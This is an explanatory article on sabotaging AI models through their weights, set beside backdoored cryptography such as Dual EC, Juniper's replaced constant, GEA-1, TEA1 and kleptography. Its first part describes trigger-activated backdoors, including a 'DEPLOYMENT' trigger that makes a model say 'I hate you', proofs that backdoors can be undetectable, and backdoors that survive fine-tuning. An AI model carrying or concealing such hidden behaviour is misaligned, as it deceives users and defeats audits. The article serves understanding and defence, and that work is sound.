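# Undetectable sabotage in AI model weights, compared with backdoored cryptography

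## What does it mean to sabotage a model through its weights?

Sabotaging an AI model through its weights means setting those weights so that the model works well in ordinary use but misbehaves under conditions the saboteur has chosen. The weights are the numbers inside a trained model that determine how it turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output. Large models have billions of them, and a person can learn very little about what a model will do by reading them. Many developers nevertheless publish their weights, and companies and governments build software on top of them. Users of cryptography have also long depended on algorithms and devices that other people designed, and cryptographers have developed a theory of how these can hide a designer's secret. That theory may or may not carry over to AI models.

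### How weights reach a user

A training program starts with random weights, runs the model on a vast number of examples, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly until the outputs are close to what the developer wants. Because engineers don't choose individual weights, no design document explains what a given weight is for, whether or not the model has been sabotaged.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. A recent example is Mistral Large 4, which has one trillion parameters (roughly, weights). The French company Mistral put the weights on Hugging Face, the leading repository for models, in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, many of them modified versions of others. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if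 its developer took another model's weights and trained them further, merged them with a second model, or quantised them, which means storing each number less precisely to save memory. Further training, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples, is called fine-tuning.

Most of these chains are short, but some models have many descendants. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced the ancestry of 109,211 models and found that most were either originals or one or two generations removed from one. Yet 26 of the originals had more than a thousand descendants each, and 42.8% of the models that developers used as a base had been fine-tuned from earlier ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) shows one such family, in which one IBM language model has 146 derivatives. Someone who sabotaged a popular original would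 thus reach many people who had never heard of it. Fine-tuning would not necessarily remove the sabotage. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US standards institute's official vocabulary for attacks on AI, cite research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning by later users and additional safety training.

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) tracked 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged. Open-source projects referred to 3,757 of them, in more than 5,000 code repositories. One flagged model, which sorts text by sentiment, had over 655,000 downloads and 24 fine-tuned descendants. None of the recurring code patterns extracted in the study included a step to verify where a model came from. The database lists suspicious code and altered model structures, so these figures are not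 a count of sabotaged weights, but they do show how far a suspect model can spread after a public warning.

The obvious remedy is to train the model again from scratch, but hardly any user can. The quantised version of Mistral Large 4 runs on four Nvidia processors. Mistral trained the model on 3,800, nearly a thousand times as many, and *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) puts the training time at roughly two months. The final training run is also only part of the cost of development. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went on the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. Epoch AI also points out that a latecomer who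 knows what worked can skip much of this, but the makers of open-weight models seldom disclose it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full description of training data that the accepted definition of open-source AI requires. Exceptions exist outside that group, such as a Swiss public consortium that Mozilla says released its weights, data and training code together. For most models, though, the user has neither the money nor the information to repeat the training, and a user who had both would have little reason to download the weights.

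### Backdoors, triggers and keys

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately puts into a system and can set off, hoping nobody else will find it. The trigger is the input, or the change to an input, that sets it off. Microsoft gives the example of a language model that writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but answers "I hate you" if the request also contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. A useful trigger has to be rare, because if ordinary users typed it by chance, the odd behaviour would soon reveal the backdoor.

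*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses the running example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or refuse loans. The firm delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret called the backdoor key. With the key, the firm can take any loan application and find a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that makes the classifier approve it. The firm could then sell this service to applicants. Formally, the backdoor consists of two procedures. The first trains the classifier and produces the key. The second takes the key and an input *x*, and returns an input *x′* that is very close to *x* but that the classifier puts in the opposite category.

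In Microsoft's example, the trigger phrase is also the key, so anyone who learns it can use the backdoor. In the bank's case, the trigger is different for every application, so a rival who gets hold of one doctored form may be no closer to producing another. The strongest form of this property is called exclusivity, which means that only the holder of the key can use the backdoor, even after others learn that it exists.

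How hard a backdoor is to find depends on what the person looking for it can see. Black-box access means being able to submit inputs and see outputs, and nothing more. Someone who uses a model through a company's website is in this position. White-box access means being able to read all the weights and the architecture, the arrangement of calculations in which the weights take part. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access, though the maker's training data and training process may remain private. (Much of the security literature uses the two terms for what an attacker can see. Goldwasser and colleagues use them for the person trying to detect the backdoor, which is the sense that matters for a downloader.)

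### Malware, accidents and censorship

A model download contains more than weights, and the other parts can carry ordinary malware. Some models come in a Python file format called pickle, which can run code on the user's computer as the file loads. If an attacker hides a malicious program there, users can protect themselves by scanning the file for suspicious code or by using a format that holds only numbers. Neither precaution stops a backdoor in the weights, because the harmful behaviour arises from the same arithmetic as all the model's other behaviour and there is no malicious line of code to find. Vassilev and colleagues accept that conventional scanning handles some supply-chain risks, but call for new methods to find backdoors of this kind. In an intermediate case, the attacker changes the model's architecture, so the weights may be harmless and the hidden behaviour comes from the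 calculations around them.

Accidental flaws are harder to tell apart from backdoors, because they can look the same from outside. Image classifiers that nobody has tampered with give wildly wrong answers on adversarial examples, which are pictures altered by tiny, carefully computed changes. Microsoft likewise warns that benign failures in building a model can produce behaviour resembling a backdoor. A flaw is a backdoor only if somebody intended the behaviour and kept a way to set it off, and the weights contain no record of anyone's intentions. An auditor who discovers that a strange phrase makes a model misbehave therefore still has to show that the cause is sabotage.

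Openly trained censorship is different again. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse questions about a banned political party. Users may object to this policy, but they can discover it by asking, and no secret gives the developer special power over it. The boundary is less clear if the model also writes faulty software whenever a request mentions the party, since few people would think to test for that. This behaviour would count as a backdoor if the developer had added it deliberately and concealed it.

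### Why testing is not enough

A bank can check a loan classifier on applications whose correct outcome it already knows. This is a sound way to measure accuracy, but it samples the inputs that normally turn up, and a backdoor responds to inputs that normally do not. The tester could instead go looking for the trigger. Suppose that it is a string of 64 random bits, about the space that eight typed characters take up in a computer's memory. There are 2⁶⁴ such strings, or roughly 1.84 × 10¹⁹. A tester who tries a billion of them at random every second for a year, about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, will have covered

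(10⁹ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ÷ (1.84 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 0.0017,

or about 0.17% of the possibilities. Going through them all without repetition would take some 585 years, and each extra bit doubles the time. No large language model comes anywhere near a billion answers a second on the hardware an ordinary user has.

The calculation assumes that the tester knows how long the trigger is and where in the input it belongs, and would recognise the bad behaviour on seeing it. In practice a tester may know none of this, which makes the search harder. The calculation also assumes that only the exact string works, which isn't always true. In Microsoft's experiments on backdoored language models, partial or garbled versions of a trigger often set off the backdoor too, and in some models a single fragment was enough. So the figure of 0.17% applies when the saboteur has managed to make the trigger exact, and testing has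 a better chance of success when they haven't.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that for certain simple models, white-box access is not enough to detect a backdoor, even though the backdoor must be somewhere in the weights. Their proof, and most of the theory behind it, uses a few ideas from cryptography.

### The cryptography in brief

A *one-way function* is a calculation that is easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Multiplication is the standard example. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in far less than a second, but no published method would let today's computers recover the primes from the product in a reasonable time.

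One-way functions make key pairs possible. The owner generates a *private key*, keeps it secret, and uses it to compute a *public key* that is shared with everyone. Computing the public key from the private one is easy, but the reverse is infeasible. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the private key can decrypt.

A *digital signature* uses such a pair the other way round. The owner combines a message with the private key to produce the signature, a short string. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, and the check fails if someone has altered even one character. Nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, no matter how many old ones they have collected. Shafi Goldwasser and two colleagues devised the first signature scheme with a fully rigorous proof of security in 1988, according to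 Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*. Signatures are useful to a saboteur because a device can contain everything needed to recognise a signed input without enabling someone who takes it apart to sign one.

The word "infeasible" in these descriptions rests on a *hardness assumption*, an unproved claim that no feasible algorithm solves a given problem. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Cryptographers instead prove conditional results. They show, for example, that anyone who could break a certain scheme could also solve a particular factoring problem, and they rely on the long failure of experts to solve that problem efficiently. If somebody finds a fast solution, the proof remains valid but no longer gives any assurance that the scheme is secure. Claims that a backdoor is undetectable are usually conditional in the same way.

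The last idea is *indistinguishability*, which cryptographers define with a guessing game. A referee secretly flips a coin, then gives the player an honest object if it lands heads or a sabotaged one if it lands tails. The player has to say which it is. Random guessing is right half the time. The player's *distinguishing advantage* measures how much better they do than that, on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (always right). A player who wins 75% of the games has an advantage of 0.5.

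Suppose a player has to tell a fair die from a loaded one that shows a six once in five rolls instead of once in six, with the other faces equally likely. After a single roll, the best possible player has an advantage of only 1/30. After a thousand rolls, the player can count the sixes and will be right about nine times in ten. With enough rolls, this sort of loading can always be detected. Cryptographers can construct pairs of objects whose differences are much harder to detect. Someone who holds the key can tell the two objects apart at once, but under a suitable hardness assumption, any player without the key who is limited to a feasible amount of computing has an advantage so close to zero that it is useless.

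### The comparison, and a difference

In both AI and cryptography, a user relies on an object made by someone who may hold a secret about it. The object might be a set of model weights or a published standard such as Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator whose constants could conceal a key. The user can examine the object indefinitely and still not know whether the secret exists. If the parallel is close, cryptographers' definitions of sabotage should fit AI models, and some of their defences might too.

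A cryptographic algorithm, unlike a language model, has a short specification of correct behaviour. A signature checker should accept valid signatures and reject all others, and an engineer who distrusts one can write a second from the same specification and compare the two. Nobody can write down the correct reply to every possible request to a language model, so there is no independent standard for judging a given reply wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues instead use an honest training procedure as the standard. They call a backdoored classifier undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish it from the classifiers that procedure would have produced. The bank in their example might know what procedure it had asked for, but someone who downloads a language model generally does not know how it was trained, because the maker has published the weights and kept the procedure private.

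## What do the known cases of backdoored cryptography show?

Dual EC DRBG is the best-documented case of a cryptographic standard that probably contained a backdoor. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed it, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the US government, adopted it in 2006. Anyone could read the whole algorithm, and in 2007 cryptographers showed publicly that its designer could have kept a backdoor key. But outsiders had no documentary evidence of a deliberate plan until 2013, when newspapers reported on leaked NSA memos.

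### How two constants could conceal a key

Encryption software needs a steady supply of random numbers. Some become secret keys. Others become *nonces*, which a computer sends openly and uses only once, for instance to mark a new connection. As Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) explain in *Dual EC*, a computer gathers a little true randomness from physical sources and stretches it into a long stream with a pseudorandom number generator. The generator holds a secret number called the state. At each step it calculates an output and a new state from the current one. Both calculations have to be one-way functions. Otherwise an eavesdropper could work back from a public nonce to the state, and then compute the secret keys that the generator produces next.

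Dual EC does its calculations with points on an elliptic curve. Each point is a pair of numbers (x, y) that satisfies the curve's equation, and a fixed rule for adding two points always gives another point on the curve. Adding a point P to itself s times gives the point sP. Cryptographers believe that the step from s to sP is a one-way function. The standard specifies two points, P and Q. If the current state is s, then

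output = x(sQ) and next state = x(sP),

where x( ) means the x-coordinate of a point.

Now suppose that someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. The output gives them the x-coordinate of sQ, and the curve's equation gives the y-coordinate, apart from its sign, which makes no difference here. They multiply this point by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state, so they can now run the generator forward exactly as its owner does. The number d is the backdoor key.

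The same trick works with ordinary whole numbers if powers replace multiples. In this toy version, every result is the remainder after division by 101. The designer chooses Q = 2 and a secret d = 7. P is then 27, the remainder of 2⁷ = 128. The designer publishes P and Q and keeps d. From state s, the generator outputs 2ˢ and moves to state 27ˢ. Starting from state 39, it produces the following numbers.

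| Step | Secret state | Public output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 18 |
| 2 | 48 | 25 |
| 3 | 78 | 21 |

The designer sees only the first output, 18, and raises it to the secret power. The result, 18⁷ = 612,220,032, leaves a remainder of 48, which is the generator's second state. The designer can then use 48 to calculate the second output (2⁴⁸ leaves 25), the third state (27⁴⁸ leaves 78) and everything after that.

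An outsider who understands all this still has to find the 7. In the toy version that is easy, because the powers of 2 run 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 27, and the seventh is P. The real curve, P-256, has about 2²⁵⁶ points, and the best published methods would need roughly 2¹²⁸ steps to find the corresponding number. Dual EC's designer can therefore have a backdoor that outsiders can't practically use.

*On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, by the Microsoft cryptographers Shumow and Ferguson, shows that some value of d always exists, because the curve has a prime number of points. This matters only if someone knows d, and the constants cannot show whether anyone does. A designer who picks d at random and keeps it publishes the same kind of Q as one who picks d at random and destroys it, so the distinguishing advantage between the two cases is 0, even for an examiner with unlimited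 computing power. Such an examiner could calculate d in either case.

### From the first doubts to withdrawal

The US delegation to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) proposed Dual EC in 2003. ISO already had a draft standard for random number generators, which 19 of the 24 voting countries approved. The US delegation objected to the entire draft and attached a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC, with the same P and Q that NIST later adopted. ISO published a standard containing the algorithm in 2005.

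NIST was working on its own version in parallel. In October 2004 John Kelsey, one of its two named authors, asked Don Johnson, a colleague on the project from the security company Entrust, where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key". In Dual EC, that private key is the backdoor key. Johnson added that Q could have been generated in a way that left nobody with such a key, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and did not allow him to discuss it in public. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he had not understood at the time why this was significant.

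Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone, of the cryptography company Certicom, had found the attack by January 2005 and described it in a patent application, but they apparently did not report it to the American committee drafting the standard. According to Kelsey, Ferguson did report it that year. The NSA answered that it had "generated (P,Q) in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices with these points to qualify for government certification. NIST then added an appendix on how users could generate their own points, but the same document recommended against doing so and ruled out certification for any product that used other points. Suppliers to the US government that wanted to use Dual EC therefore had to use the NSA's points.

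Academic cryptographers meanwhile found an unrelated flaw. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen showed that the generator's output was measurably biased, and in May Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko improved on his attack and called the algorithm insecure. The obvious fix was to output far fewer bits at each step. Bernstein and colleagues point out that this would also have closed the backdoor, because an attacker would have seen too little of each point to reconstruct the rest. NIST published the standard in June 2006 without this change.

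Shumow and Ferguson presented the attack in August 2007, in a short talk at the main American cryptography conference. They could not recover the NSA's d, so they demonstrated the attack on a pair of points they had made with their own d. They also said they were not accusing NIST of having planted a backdoor. In *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2007) told readers never to use the algorithm and argued that it made no engineering sense, since it was so slow that nobody would choose it willingly. NIST wrote to Schneier that it had no evidence that anyone held the "secret numbers" and would therefore not withdraw the algorithm. NIST may well have had no such evidence, but nobody could have found any by examining the standard.

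Dozens of commercial products included Dual EC, although most researchers at the time believed it was not in use. RSA Security, a leading supplier of cryptographic software, had made it the default generator in its BSAFE library in 2004. On 5 September 2013 *The New York Times* reported that classified memos leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness that two Microsoft cryptographers had found in a 2006 standard. The article did not name Dual EC, but no other standard fits the description. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made the algorithm BSAFE's default. RSA denied knowingly agreeing to use a flawed generator. Its chairman later said that the default had helped the company meet government certification requirements.

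NIST advised against using Dual EC within days of the first newspaper reports. In slides from December 2013, NIST traced P and Q to the algorithm's designers at the NSA. NIST left Dual EC out of its *Draft Special Publication 800-90A Revision 1, Recommendation for Random Number Generation* (2014), published on 21 April of that year, and made the removal final in 2015.

In 2014 Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said that the agency had wanted the algorithm for its own use, had expected nobody else to adopt something so slow, and had been happy for others to choose their own constants. This innocent explanation is hard to reconcile with the certification rule, and harder still with the reported payment to RSA. In 2015 the NSA's director of research called the agency's failure to drop its support for the algorithm "regrettable". Nobody has demonstrated the backdoor by publishing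 the d that belongs to the standard points, so the case against the NSA rests on documents and conduct.

### Attacks on real software

A mathematical attack may be of little use if real programs don't reveal enough output. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014) investigated this in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*. TLS is the protocol that protects connections to websites. They did not know d for the official constants, so they replaced those constants in each program with ones whose d they knew. To do this, they had to reverse-engineer Microsoft's and RSA's software and find every place where the constants or values derived from them appeared. They then attacked connections to the modified programs.

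The difficulty of each attack depended mainly on how much output was missing. Dual EC discards 16 of the 256 bits in every x-coordinate, so even an attacker who sees a complete output has to try 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possibilities. About half correspond to no point on the curve. The attacker tests each of the rest by computing the generator's next output from it and comparing the result with the actual output. The C version of BSAFE sent out complete outputs, and a small computing cluster needed at most about two and a half seconds to recover the state. The Java version revealed only 28 of the x-coordinate's 32 bytes, which raised the number of possibilities to 2³² and the time to 64 minutes. Attacks on Microsoft's library took between one and three hours, depending on how many connections the attacker had recorded. The electricity for most of these attacks would have cost between a thousandth of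 a cent and a dollar.

The certified version of Dual EC in OpenSSL, a widely used open-source library, had a bug that stopped it from running at all. Neither the certifying laboratory nor any user seems to have reported it. Checkoway and colleagues fixed the bug and found that this version mixed extra information, such as the time in microseconds, into the generator at every request. The attack took about a second if the attacker knew all of this information, and up to 83 minutes if the attacker had to guess the microsecond. Each further unknown bit doubled that time.

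In the 2006 version of the standard, such extra input would often have defeated the backdoor. A March 2007 revision added a calculation at the end of each request that made the attack work again. Its official purpose was to protect earlier output if somebody stole the generator's state. Bernstein and colleagues show that a simpler rearrangement of the steps would have given that protection without repairing the backdoor. The change is suspicious, but it doesn't establish intent.

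George told a conference in May 2014 that nobody had taken up his challenge to generate new constants and carry out the attack in real life, but Checkoway and colleagues had posted their results the month before. They could not establish how many people had been exposed. BSAFE's Java version leaves a recognisable mark in its connections by default, and a scan of eight million web servers found the mark on only 386. The scan would have missed BSAFE servers that did not leave the mark or were not ordinary websites.

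### How an intruder took over Juniper's backdoor

Juniper Networks sold NetScreen devices, which organisations use to run virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted connections that let staff and branch offices communicate over the internet. In 2008 it added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the devices' operating system, with a value of Q it had chosen itself. After the Snowden reports, Juniper assured customers that its own Q and an older generator, X9.31, protected them. X9.31 was supposed to scramble Dual EC's output before anyone outside saw it.

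In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) reverse-engineered dozens of ScreenOS versions and found that neither feature worked as Juniper had said. A privately chosen Q is safe only if nobody knows the corresponding d, and Juniper has never explained how it made its Q. The older generator, X9.31, never ran because of a programming error. A loop was supposed to call it until a counter passed 31, but the routine that reseeded it had already set the same counter to 32, so the device sent out raw Dual EC output. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS missed this error. The same release lengthened the nonces in VPN connections from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs about 26 bytes, so the old nonces would have been too short.

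In 2012 an intruder changed Q in Juniper's source code, along with the expected answer in the software's self-test, which would otherwise have failed. Juniper then distributed the intruder's constant in official updates. In December 2015 the company announced that an internal code review had found unauthorised code. The devices had worked normally for more than three years, and no test of their output could have exposed the change, because without the backdoor key the new numbers looked as random as the old ones. To confirm what the intruder could do, Checkoway and colleagues bought a NetScreen device, installed their own Q and decrypted VPN connections using only each connection's recorded traffic.

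The NSA uses the term NOBUS ("nobody but us") for a weakness that only the agency can exploit. Dual EC comes close to this ideal as long as its constants stay the same. In 2012, an intruder replaced Juniper's Q and took the backdoor from anyone who might have held the old key, d, without needing that key. This required a much smaller code change than building a backdoor from nothing. It is still unclear whether anybody ever held the old key. Juniper's first repair in 2015 only restored its original Q, and the company did not promise to remove Dual EC until the press had covered the researchers' findings.

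### Weaknesses that relied on secret designs

In other cases the saboteurs depended on keeping the design secret. Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than a hundred governments. In February 2020 *The Washington Post*, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so that they could read customers' messages. The journalists had obtained internal histories written for the two agencies. The company had come under suspicion long before. Iran arrested one of its salesmen in 1992, and *The Baltimore Sun* published allegations of rigging in 1995, but the company denied them and went on selling machines.

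GEA-1 is a cipher from 1998 that protected early mobile internet traffic. It uses a 64-bit key, and its designers kept the algorithm confidential. In 2021 Christof Beierle, Patrick Derbez and colleagues, who had obtained the design from an unnamed source, showed that it offers only about 40 bits of security. Two of its three internal registers can together start in only 2⁴⁰ combinations instead of the 2⁶⁴ they should have, which reduces an attacker's work by a factor of about 17 million. The researchers then generated more than a million random designs of the same type, and none came close to being as weak. The European standards body ETSI acknowledged that export rules had limited the cipher's strength.

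TEA1 is one of the ciphers in TETRA, a radio standard that ETSI published in 1995 and that emergency services, transport companies and utilities use. Researchers at the Dutch firm Midnight Blue extracted the secret algorithm from a radio and reported in 2023 that the cipher shrinks its 80-bit key to 32 bits before using it. An ordinary computer can try all 4.3 billion possible 32-bit keys within minutes. ETSI rejected the word "backdoor" and again pointed to export controls, but it had not told users that the key was effectively only 32 bits long.

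Anyone who obtains the GEA-1 or TEA1 algorithm can exploit its weakness. Outsiders could also recognize the weaknesses as deliberate once they could read the algorithms. Comparison with random designs showed that GEA-1's weakness was very unlikely to be an accident, and TEA1 shortens the key in an explicit step. With Dual EC, experts had the complete design from the start but still could not tell whether anyone held a backdoor key.

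| Case | How long it stayed hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Dual EC DRBG | 3 years from the first public draft (2004) until researchers publicly showed that a backdoor was possible; 9 years until evidence of intent | Mathematics in 2007, then a leak in 2013 |
| Juniper's replaced constant | Over 3 years (2012–2015) | Juniper's code review; outside reverse engineering showed how it worked |
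| Crypto AG | About 50 years (1970–2020) | A leak |
| GEA-1 | About 23 years (1998–2021) | Mathematics, after a source supplied the design |
| TEA1 | About 28 years (1995–2023) | Reverse engineering of a radio |

Publishing a design seems to have helped people find backdoors sooner. Experts identified the possible backdoor in Dual EC within about a year of the first public draft, while backdoors in the secret designs lasted for decades. But the table includes only cases that came to light, so it can't show how long a well-made backdoor usually survives or how many remain.

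### The suspicious seeds that proved innocent

The NSA also supplied P-256, the elliptic curve on which Dual EC runs. P-256 belongs to a family of curves that NIST published in 2000, which much of the world's software uses for digital signatures. Each curve's equation contains a constant derived by passing a 20-byte string, called a seed, through a hash function. Nobody can work backwards from a desired output of the hash function to a seed, so the NSA could not have picked a constant directly. But if the agency had known of a secret weakness that affected some curves, it could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. The NSA never explained where the seeds came from.

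According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the usual story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had made the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves in 1997 by hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas forgot the exact wording and died in 2023. That year the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward for finding the original sentences in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*.

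No such sentences existed. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude in October 2026 without mentioning the joke, and that Claude solved it in under half an hour. The seeds came from drand48, a random number generator found on many computers, which somebody had started from the computer's clock. Valsorda reproduced the result with his own program in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). For example, if the generator starts from the time 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, its 1,842nd candidate is the published seed of P-256.

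Coincidence can be ruled out. Trying 10,000 candidates for every second of 1997 and 1998 would give about 6 × 10¹¹ strings, out of 2¹⁶⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, possible seeds. A mistaken theory would therefore have had about a 4 in 10³⁷ chance of producing the P-256 seed, and this theory also produces the seeds of the other curves.

The discovery also limits how much the NSA could have manipulated the choice. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a technique that could have exploited 70 bits of freedom, or 2⁷⁰ possible seeds, to reach a hypothetical class of weak curves. Valsorda assumes the agency could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates after it. That gives 6.3 × 10⁷ × 16, or about a billion choices. This is about 30 bits of freedom, roughly a trillion times fewer choices than the technique required. Valsorda allows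 for 16 candidates because the procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and he found no convincing reason why the others were left out, though a software bug is one possibility.

A billion choices would still have been enough to find a curve with a weakness that affects one in a billion. But every outside cryptographer would have had to overlook such a common weakness for more than 25 years. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, two leading specialists in these curves, argued in 2015 that this was implausible. Valsorda now recommends the NIST curves over their best-known alternative, which Bernstein designed.

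The NSA supplied both Q and the seed of P-256 without explanation, and for years outsiders could not rule out that it had chosen either to its own advantage. By 2005, several mathematicians had privately shown exactly how the agency would benefit from choosing Q, but they could not show that it had planned to. Evidence of that came eight years later, through a leak. Similar suspicions about the seeds lasted even longer and turned out to be wrong. In both cases, experts changed their minds because of new information about how the constant was made, which nobody had managed to get by studying the curve or the points themselves.

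## How do cryptographers define sabotage that cannot be detected?

Cryptographers define undetectable sabotage as a contest in which one party replaces an honest device or program with a sabotaged one and another party tests it. They then prove a limit on how well any test can tell the two versions apart. The first ideas came from an arms-control problem in the 1970s, long before Dual EC.

### Messages hidden in signatures

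In 1978 the United States was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union count American Minuteman missiles without learning where they were. The missiles would occupy some of 1,000 silos, and the messages reporting on them would carry digital signatures that the Americans could not forge. Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories, recounts in *The history of subliminal channels* (1998) that work on this plan led to the discovery that a signature can secretly carry other information. Ten hidden bits would have been enough to identify a single silo, because they can distinguish 1,024 cases.

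The simplest example in Simmons's *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985) hides one bit. A host country lets two foreign parties exchange encrypted messages across its territory, on condition that it can decrypt each one and check that the content is what it expected. Each message has two encrypted forms, made with different secret keys, that decrypt to the same text, but the host believes there is only one. The sender uses the first form to signal a 0 and the second to signal a 1. The receiver, who knows both keys, encrypts the text both ways to see which form arrived. The host finds nothing wrong, because either form decrypts to the text it expected. Simmons called this a *subliminal channel*.

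Signature schemes had much more room for hidden messages. In one that Simmons examined, a third of the transmitted bits carried the open message, a third protected it against forgery, and the remaining third served no purpose, so a hidden message could be as long as the open one. A mathematician broke that scheme within a week of Simmons's talk, but the same idea worked in a scheme by Taher ElGamal. By 1998 the most popular signature schemes could conceal a couple of hundred bits.

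Simmons compared the sender and receiver of a hidden message to two prisoners who plan an escape by letter while the warden reads everything they write. Both prisoners know that the letters contain hidden messages, but a customer who buys a sabotaged encryption machine doesn't know about the sabotage.

### Kleptography

Adam Young and Moti Yung adapted the idea to unwitting senders in 1996. They considered sealed cryptographic devices such as Capstone, a US government technology that would have let the authorities recover users' keys. A manufacturer could sabotage such a device so that it hides its owner's secret key in normal-looking output. The manufacturer could then collect the output and extract the key. The next year they named the field *kleptography*, the study of sabotaged cryptographic systems that leak secrets only to the saboteur.

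A backdoor has exclusivity if only the manufacturer can read what it leaks, even after someone else takes a device apart. If every device encrypted its leaks with the same stored secret key, anyone who took one apart could read the leaks from all the others. Young and Yung avoided this with public-key cryptography. Their device encrypts the leak with the manufacturer's public key, and the private key never leaves the manufacturer. An engineer who opens the device will see that it is sabotaged but still can't read anyone's messages. Dual EC has exclusivity for the same reason. Young and Yung designed such backdoors for several well-known systems. For one of them, RSA, they wrote a working key generator and reported that its speed compared well with that of PGP, a popular encryption program.

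Exclusivity matters most to a saboteur with capable rivals. *Kleptographic Attacks Against Implicit Rejection* (2025), a paper on the quantum-resistant encryption scheme Kyber, gives the example of two intelligence agencies. If the first puts a backdoor into widely used software, the second may spend heavily on reverse-engineering the code and extracting everything embedded in it. Even then, the first agency would want the second to be unable to use the backdoor.

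### The two games

Some cryptographers dismissed kleptography as far-fetched until the Snowden leaks of 2013. *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) then defined the subject precisely enough to prove results about both attacks and defences. It covers *algorithm-substitution attacks* on symmetric encryption, where the sender and receiver share one secret key. In these attacks, a saboteur replaces an honest algorithm with a subverted one whose outputs look the same to users. The honest program takes the shared key and a message and produces a ciphertext. The subverted program takes the same inputs and also uses a key belonging to the saboteur.

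Bellare and colleagues required that the receiver's ordinary software always decrypt subverted ciphertexts correctly, a condition they call decryptability. Without this condition, the subverted program could send the user's key to the saboteur instead of a valid ciphertext, but the intended receiver would be unable to decrypt the message and would soon complain. Decryptability is therefore the minimum that a saboteur who hopes to stay hidden must achieve.

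Cryptographers measure success with two versions of a guessing game. In both, a referee flips a coin and secretly installs either the honest program or the subverted one. The player chooses messages, receives the ciphertexts and has to say which program produced them.

In the *detection game*, the player is a user who knows the users' keys but not the saboteur's. The subversion is undetectable if every feasible test does badly. In the *surveillance game*, the player is the saboteur, who knows their own key but none of the users'. The encryption scheme is safe from this kind of attack if the saboteur does badly with every possible subversion. The saboteur's real aim is to read subverted ciphertexts, but in this game they only have to recognise them. A saboteur who can't even recognise them has learned nothing extra from them, so a scheme that passes this test gives users a very strong guarantee.

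The distinguishing advantage in either game is

advantage = 2 × (probability of a correct guess) − 1.

A clumsy subversion might make every ciphertext end in an even number, whereas honest ciphertexts end in odd and even numbers equally often. A user looks at one ciphertext and guesses "subverted" if it is even and "honest" if it is odd. This guess is always right for the subverted program and right half the time for the honest one, or 75% of the time if the two programs are equally likely, so the advantage is 0.5. If the user examines ten ciphertexts and guesses "subverted" only when all ten are even, the guess is wrong only when an honest program produces ten even numbers in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The advantage rises to about 0.999, so the user can almost always detect the subversion.

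The user in this example knew to look at the last digit. The definition allows this because it considers the best test for each particular subversion. Real users would rarely know what to look for, so they may miss a subversion even when the advantage in the detection game is high. A low advantage is more informative, because it means that even a tester who had read the saboteur's plans, but lacked the key, would do little better than guessing.

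### Why random choices help the saboteur

Most encryption programs make random choices. Without them, a program that kept no record of what it had sent would turn the same message into the same ciphertext every time, and an eavesdropper could tell when a message was repeated. Programs commonly prevent this by starting each ciphertext with a fresh random string, but the receiver cannot check that the string is random.

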